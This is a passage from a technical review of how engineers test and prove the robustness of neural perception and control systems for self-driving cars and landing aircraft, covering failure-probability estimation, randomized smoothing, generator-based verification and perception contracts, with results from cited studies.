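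Readers also need to know the tested range to interpret the brightness scores. All ten non-zero sizes in the runway table are multiples of 1/124 after rounding. Since the grid points are half a brightness level apart, this implies a range about 62 levels wide, roughly a quarter of the full scale. The baseline's score of 0.927 for misses therefore means it tolerates about 57 levels in total. A score in physical units, with the end points of the tolerated interval, would be easier to use.

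### Weighting shifts by frequency

The size of S counts all values of epsilon equally, however unlikely they are. A better score for ordinary use is the probability that a randomly encountered epsilon lies in S. If w is the frequency of each grid point in use, the score is

(sum of w over the points in S) / (sum of w over all points).

This score also does not depend on units, because changing the scale changes the frequencies to match. If visibility is above 100 metres 99.9% of the time, the car in the fog example scores 0.999 on either scale.

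In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues use the same weighting to estimate failure probabilities. They tested a network that detects a runway in flight simulator images, varying the approach angle and distance to the runway. In each round, they used a Gaussian process to choose three new tests: one where its predictions were uncertain, one near the estimated boundary between success and failure, and one in a likely failure region.

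The network failed in 571 of the 999 tests, or 57.2%. Weighted by how often Moss and colleagues expected each condition in use, the failure probability was 0.58%. The 57.2% is high because the search targeted failures, so it measures neither the failure probability in use nor the share of the parameter range that fails. Random sampling from normal approaches would have found about six failures in 999 tests. With the targeted search, the estimate settled after just over 400 tests.

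The weighted figure depends heavily on the assumed frequencies, as Moss and colleagues warn. They assumed approach angles with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, which gives an angle above 5 degrees a probability of about 0.003%. With a standard deviation of 1 degree, the probability would be about 2.3%, or about 700 times as high. They recommend learning the frequencies from recorded flights.

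Frequencies are not useful against an attacker. If the attacker must use the same epsilon for all inputs, a more relevant measure is the distance from epsilon = 0 to the nearest value the system does not tolerate.

### Averages can hide rare crashes

F is an average, so epsilon can stay inside S even when a few cases among thousands end in disaster. In the driving study, the safety cost is a distance, presumably in metres. If a shift turned one situation with a gap of 5 metres into a collision, the average over 12,452 situations would rise by 0.0004. It would take about 50 such collisions to raise the average by 0.02, the full value of the limit.

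Engineers can instead define the cost as 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and set c to the highest acceptable crash probability. Small crash probabilities then take many simulations to estimate. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) explains that N random simulations estimate a small probability P with a relative error of about 1/√(N × P). Estimating a probability of one in a million with a relative error of 1% therefore requires ten billion simulations for a single value of epsilon.

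Importance sampling reduces the number of simulations needed to estimate a failure rate by making failures more common in the simulation and correcting for this afterwards. Each simulated failure has weight p/q, where p is the probability of that sequence of events in the original model and q is its probability in the modified one.

Innes and Ramamoorthy simulated a car following another at 70 km/h, 15 metres behind, until the car in front brakes. They used a learned model to reproduce the rate at which a real detector misses vehicles in photographs. The car never crashed in 10,000 ordinary simulations. They then ran ten rounds of 100 simulations to learn which misses to make more likely, after which 52 of 100 runs ended in a crash. The estimated crash probability was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, with a standard error almost as large as the estimate.

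The most likely crashes contribute most to the crash probability, so a method can produce many crashes and still estimate that probability badly. A simpler way of forcing misses caused 77 crashes in 100 runs, but it found only extremely unlikely sequences, so its estimate of about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸ was far too low.

Even the better estimate may be much too low for real roads. The model draws each miss independently, given the other vehicle's type, position and orientation, and how much of it is hidden. Fog or mud would produce long runs of misses much more often than this model does. To find which fog densities the system tolerates, engineers would need to add fog to the detector model and repeat the estimate for each density.

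### More parameters

The number of grid points grows quickly with the number of parameters. With 21 values for each parameter, two parameters give 441 points and six give about 86 million. A Gaussian process does not need a measurement at every point, but it needs more measurements to cover a larger space. The time to fit it grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so doubling them makes each fit take about eight times as long.

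The size of S, the set of shifts a system tolerates, tends to shrink as a fraction of the tested space when parameters are added. If a system tolerates half the range of each parameter, regardless of the others, S fills 1/4 of the space with two parameters and 1/64 with six. Engineers therefore cannot compare sizes from tests with different numbers of parameters. They can reduce the number of parameters by varying a physical cause, such as fog density, that determines several sensor errors at once.

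Checking an estimated set is much easier than finding it. Li and colleagues ran 30 landings under random conditions inside their set, and all 30 stayed within the approach path. Eight of the ten landings under conditions they had removed from the set left the path. They ran the same check on a drone that flies through gates in varying fog and darkness. The drone succeeded in all 20 flights inside the set and failed in 19 of 20 outside it.

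The number of runs needed for such a check does not depend on the number of parameters. With 30 successes in 30 random runs, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of such runs would fail. To get the bound on the failure rate below 1%, they would need about 300 runs without a failure.

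## Proving behaviour over a whole range of shifts

Even 300 successful landings can miss a narrow band of conditions in which an aircraft always fails. If the band makes up 0.1% of the tested range, 300 random runs have a 74% chance of all missing it. More runs make an undiscovered band less likely, but no number of runs covers every value of a continuous epsilon. Covering every value requires a proof that uses some known structure of the shift, the network or the controller.

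Researchers can prove behaviour over a range of shifts by averaging a network's decisions over random perturbations of its input, by analysing the network together with a function that generates its input images, or by showing that the controller can tolerate every error perception is likely to make. Each approach needs an assumption about the real inputs, and the proof's value on a road depends mostly on whether that assumption holds there.

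*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes guarantees that hold for every input in a set from guarantees that hold with high probability for an input drawn at random from it. The second kind is weaker than it sounds because it does not cover inputs chosen by an attacker.

### Voting over random values of epsilon

Suppose a network decides from one image whether to brake. Smoothing replaces that decision with a vote. A program makes many copies of the image and changes the brightness of each by a random amount u, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 20 grey levels. The network makes one decision per copy, and the most common decision wins. Suppose at least 90% of the votes are for braking.

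If the street now becomes brighter by b levels, the copies differ from the original image by b + u, which is normal with mean b. The network's decision for any given total change is the same as before, and only the probabilities of those changes have moved. In the worst case, the network brakes for every total change below some limit and for none above it, because an upward shift then takes away as many braking votes as possible. For braking to have 90% of the votes at the start, this limit must be 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or 25.6 levels. The share of votes for braking after the shift is therefore at least

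Φ((25.6 − b) / 20),

where Φ is again the normal probability function. This is 78% at b = 10, 61% at b = 20 and exactly half at b = 25.6. Braking therefore keeps its majority for every shift of less than 25.6 levels, and the same argument covers darker images.

The proof works for a network of any size because it depends only on the network's 90% agreement, which is estimated by sampling. For brightness changes, *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) uses 100,000 random copies of each image and accepts a 0.1% chance of overestimating the agreement. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the certified range is only about 3.8 standard deviations, or 76 levels in this example. A larger standard deviation would extend the range, but the images would be more heavily distorted and the votes would agree less often.

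The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original network, so the car has to compute the vote while it drives. With 100 votes per image, the Zoe's six cameras would require 7,200 network runs a second.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 500 ImageNet photographs, allowing brightness to rise or fall by up to 40% of the full scale (102 levels). For 70.0% of the photographs, they certified that the vote gives the correct label over the whole range. The vote was still 70.4% accurate under the strongest attack they tried within that range, so at most two more photographs could have been certified. The same kind of attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 74.4% to 18.4%, although part of the voting network's advantage comes from being trained on altered images.

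Each photograph can have its own worst brightness, so this result bounds the opponent's measure, E[max over epsilon of cost], which is the largest of the three measures compared earlier. If a wrong label costs 1, the average cost F(epsilon) on these photographs is at most 0.30 for every epsilon in the range. The whole range is therefore in the tolerated set for any limit c above 0.30.

### Why clipping breaks the argument

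The proof requires that adding b and then u gives the same image as adding b + u once. Clipping pixel values at 255 breaks this. If a patch of sky has a pixel value of 240, brightening it by 30 gives 255, and a random change of −30 then gives 225, whereas a single change of 0 leaves it at 240. The vote on the brightened image therefore includes images that never occur in the vote on the original, and the 90% agreement does not cover them.

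The brightness formula in TSS doesn't clip pixel values, so a sky value of 240 can become 342, which an 8-bit camera can't record. The proof still holds for an image whose pixel values all lie between 26 and 229, because shifts of up to 25.6 levels don't clip any of them and the voting program can add its own changes without clipping. A street image with a bright sky or deep shadows doesn't meet this condition.

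Engineers could treat the clipped part as a small additional error. Li and colleagues prove some results that allow for such an error, but in their test on handwritten digits the allowance was 0.05, on a scale where turning one pixel from black to white counts as 1. Clipping a single pixel by 13 levels would use up that allowance.

For brightness alone, a simpler proof is to run the network on every whole-number shift from −25 to 25, clipping included. There are only 51 of these, because pixel values in an 8-bit image are whole numbers. Smoothing is more useful for continuous or combined changes. It certified 32.8% of the photographs against blur, brightness, contrast and sideways movement together, within narrower limits.

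Rotation breaks the rule in another way, because two turns of 15 degrees blend neighbouring pixels differently from one turn of 30. Li and colleagues therefore take the vote over copies of the image with random pixel noise instead. They rotate the image to many closely spaced angles, certify a small distance around each result, and prove that the image at every angle in between lies within one of those distances. This certified 30.4% of the photographs for all rotations of up to 30 degrees either way.

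These results concern labels, but a planner often outputs a number, such as a steering angle. The median can then replace the vote. By the same reasoning, the median after a shift of 10 levels lies between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the steering angles for the unshifted image. Networks that label every pixel are harder to certify because, as Hashemi and colleagues explain, the possible errors of the separate certificates add up. With a million pixels and a 0.1% chance of error for each, the combined certificate guarantees nothing.

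### Joining a generator to the controller

A verification tool can instead work through a network's arithmetic. It takes a range of inputs and calculates limits on the output of each layer until it reaches the steering command. Clipping is no obstacle for such a tool. Many networks use an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and

clip(x + epsilon, 0, 255) = ReLU(x + epsilon) − ReLU(x + epsilon − 255).

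Engineers can therefore add p_epsilon to the network as an extra first layer, with epsilon as the only input. The resulting proof covers every brightness in a range, but only for one recorded image x. To cover every view the system might encounter, they need a function that produces those views.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a generator to produce images like those from a camera on the wing of a taxiing aircraft. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two latent numbers that represent other variation, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. They fed the generator's 8 by 16 greyscale images into the steering network, so the combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

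The analysis divided distances of up to 11 metres from the centre line and heading errors of up to 30 degrees into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a tool calculated the smallest and largest steering angle over every position in the cell and every allowed pair of latent numbers. The equations of motion then gave all the cells that the aircraft could reach next. This proved that an aircraft starting on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees will be close to the centre line within 16 seconds and stay there. The latent numbers can take their worst values at every step, so the proof also covers an opponent who picks among the generator's images as the aircraft moves.

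The proof covers only images the generator can produce. The generator learned from 10,000 simulator images of a 200-metre stretch of one runway. To test its coverage, Katz and colleagues calculated the distance from each of these images to the closest one the generator can produce. Recall is the share of images for which this distance is below a chosen limit. A distance of 1 is equivalent to turning one pixel from black to white, or changing all 128 pixels by about 23 levels each. The chosen generator had higher recall than an alternative that produced only views between the centre-line dashes.

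Recall on training images does not measure how well the generator covers rain, evening light or another runway. Even with high recall, the proof is incomplete, because a real image that is only close to a generated one could still produce a different steering angle. Katz and colleagues also excluded latent values outside −0.8 to 0.8, where the generator often produced flawed images. This removed 36% of the latent range, but they report little loss of recall.

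### More precise proofs and larger images

Calculated limits are often much wider than the true range. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a calculation that treats the two terms as unrelated gives a range from −1 to 1. The taxiing proof loses precision in a similar way when it combines every steering angle found for a cell with every position in that cell. It loses more when it rounds the reachable area up to whole cells after each step.

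Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, reduced both losses by analysing the generator, controller and aircraft motion together and by calculating two steps before rounding. The first change shrank the area in which the aircraft is proven to settle from 661 cells to 383, and adding the second shrank it to 240. The aircraft behaves the same in all three cases, but the proof becomes more precise. Two-step analysis took about 3,950 machine-hours, compared with 51 for one step.

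They also analysed a car that brakes for a stopped vehicle, using 32-by-32-pixel images and dividing the distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Simulations found crashes from 3,463 cells. With one-step analysis and 20 commands a second, they could not prove any cell safe, even those where the car was almost stationary and 60 metres away. Each cell is 60 centimetres long, and a car moving at 0.3 metres per second covers 1.5 centimetres between commands. If the car can reach any part of the next cell, the analysis counts the whole cell as reachable. Over many steps, this overestimate extends to the obstacle.

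The three-step analysis proved 2,669 cells safe and left 3,868 undecided. When the controller issued only 5 commands a second, the undecided share fell from 38.7% to 3.5%, because the car moves farther between commands and rounding matters less. However, the car crashed slightly more often in simulation at this lower rate, so a controller that is easier to prove safe can still crash more often.

The braking proof covers very little variation in appearance. The generator was trained on four latent numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, but the proof limits each of them to within 0.01 of zero. Four random draws would all fall in that range about four times in a billion, so the result is close to a proof for one view of the vehicle at each distance. Cai and colleagues leave wider latent ranges and sharper images to future work.

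### SEVIN and changes in brightness or blur

In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) apply a method called SEVIN to larger images, of 80 by 64 grey pixels, from the CARLA simulator. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to eight numbers and redraws it from them. They then group the compressed images by steering angle and enclose each group in a region. A tool checks whether the controller steers within the right range for every image that can be redrawn from a region. For example, no image from the left-turn region must make the car steer right.

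Both controllers tested met all five requirements on ordinary images. For altered images, the autoencoder was retrained on a mix of ordinary images and images with changed brightness or vertical motion blur.

| Change in the training images | Requirements met by NvidiaNet | Requirements met by ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness 80% to 120% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Brightness 60% to 140% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
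| Brightness 50% to 150% | Not reported | 3 of 5 |
| Blur of 1 or 2 pixels | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Blur of 3 or 4 pixels | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Blur of 5 or 6 pixels | Not reported | 5 of 5 |

Each successful check took less than two seconds. The proof covers whatever the autoencoder redraws from each region, while the percentages describe the images used to train the autoencoder. Brightness is not an input to the joined network, so the tool cannot check a range of it, and the table does not prove that ResNet18 tolerates every brightness from 60% to 140%.

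The method also assumes that the same range of steering angles is correct for every point in a region, including points between recorded images, where nobody has checked the correct angle. One of the paper's formulas groups images by the controller's own output. If the groups were made that way, the requirements test the controller's consistency more than its correctness. The method further assumes that the controller steers almost identically for a real image and its redrawn version, with a target difference of about 1%. The proofs are open loop, so they don't show whether the car stays in its lane.

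### The gap between generated and real images

A proof can allow for an imperfect image generator by covering a margin around each generated image. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that every real image lies within a distance r of one the generator can produce. Under this assumption, a controller that is safe for all images within r of the generated ones is also safe with the real camera.

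They give no measured value for r, and no finite test could establish one for every image. If 10,000 new images all lay within r, engineers could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of images from the same conditions lie outside it. At 12 images a second, that allows one such image about every five minutes. A test in clear weather would not establish r for fog.

Ma and colleagues call their guarantee semi-probabilistic because it covers the worst case for the generator's ten latent numbers but only a random sample of starting positions. They take 2,000 starting positions and check whether the vehicle provably stays in its lane for a set number of steps from each. If a share v of N positions passes, the share of all starting positions that are safe is, with confidence 1 − a, at least

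v − √(ln(2/a) / (2N)).

For 2,000 positions and 95% confidence, the deduction is 3 percentage points, so the formula guarantees 97% if every position passes. This bound is cautious, because the calculation used for the successful landings would give 99.85%.

They also trained controllers to make the calculated limits narrow. This raised the guaranteed share above that of three earlier methods for a simulated aircraft, a simulated car and a small physical car. All the images were again 8 by 16 pixels, while the driving planner LTF takes in about 6,000 times as many values.

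### Perception contracts

A perception contract bounds the error in the perception module's estimate for each situation. Engineers then prove that the controller stays safe under any error within those bounds, so they don't need to model images.

Suppose the Zoe must stay within 0.8 metres of the centre of its lane, and each second its controller moves it sideways by half its estimated offset. If the true offset is p and the estimate is wrong by at most e, the next offset is at most 0.5 × |p| + 0.5 × e. This is within 0.8 metres if e ≤ 1.6 − |p|. The contract can therefore allow an error of 1.6 metres at the centre but only 0.8 metres at the edge of the permitted area.

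The proof has two conditions. Correctness means that every allowed error leaves the car within the permitted area after one step. Conformance means that perception never makes a larger error than the contract allows, at any position in that area and under any of the chosen conditions. If both hold, the car is still in the permitted area after the first step, so the same argument applies to the next one. Correctness is proved mathematically, but the evidence for conformance is usually data. Engineers can test conformance open loop, for example by measuring perception errors at each fog density, and the proof then extends the result to closed loop.

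Some versions of this proof require an initial estimate of the states a system can reach, so that engineers can limit the errors in those states. This seems circular, because the error limits are then used to prove which states the system can reach. In their work on landing aircraft, Li and colleagues argue that the initial estimate can be very rough, as long as it includes every reachable state. Engineers can then use the contract to prove much tighter limits on the reachable states.

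Measurements cover only some positions, so engineers need an assumption about the positions between them. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) assumes that near each training point the error changes no faster than a slope L. If the error is 0.1 metres at a measured position and L is 0.5, the error 0.2 metres away is at most 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2 metres. *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (2022) uses similar reasoning to bound the error over a whole region. The slope is hard to determine for a camera, because a small movement that hides a lane marking behind a parked car can change the error suddenly.

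A moving car poses another difficulty because its controller has only an estimate of the car's position. An inverse contract gives the set of true states that could have produced a given estimate. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learned one from data for a quadcopter's camera. The learned set contains the true state with high probability but not certainty. A controller that used the contract landed the quadcopter safely, while one without it failed.

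In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use an inverse contract to correct perception during driving. Their program picks the riskiest of the possible states, such as the one with the shortest gap to the car ahead, and passes it to the controller as the true state. They prove that this keeps the car safe if the contract always holds, if the controller is safe with perfect perception, and if any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

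The correction was tested in CARLA with three controllers on three roads in six kinds of weather. With perfect perception, all 54 combinations were safe. With real detectors, only the 9 in clear weather were safe without the correction. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe. Those 33 drives took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception, so the correction did not make the car safe merely by slowing it down.

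The proof does not apply to this test as a whole, because the learned contract held for only 91.2% of new test data. Miao and colleagues trace all 12 remaining failures to states outside the contract. Nine of the 12 occurred with one controller and none with another, so the effect of a broken contract also depends on the controller. Heavier fog and rain did not always lead to more failures. The correction failed in one of nine cases at the second-heaviest level, but in four of nine at the next lighter level.
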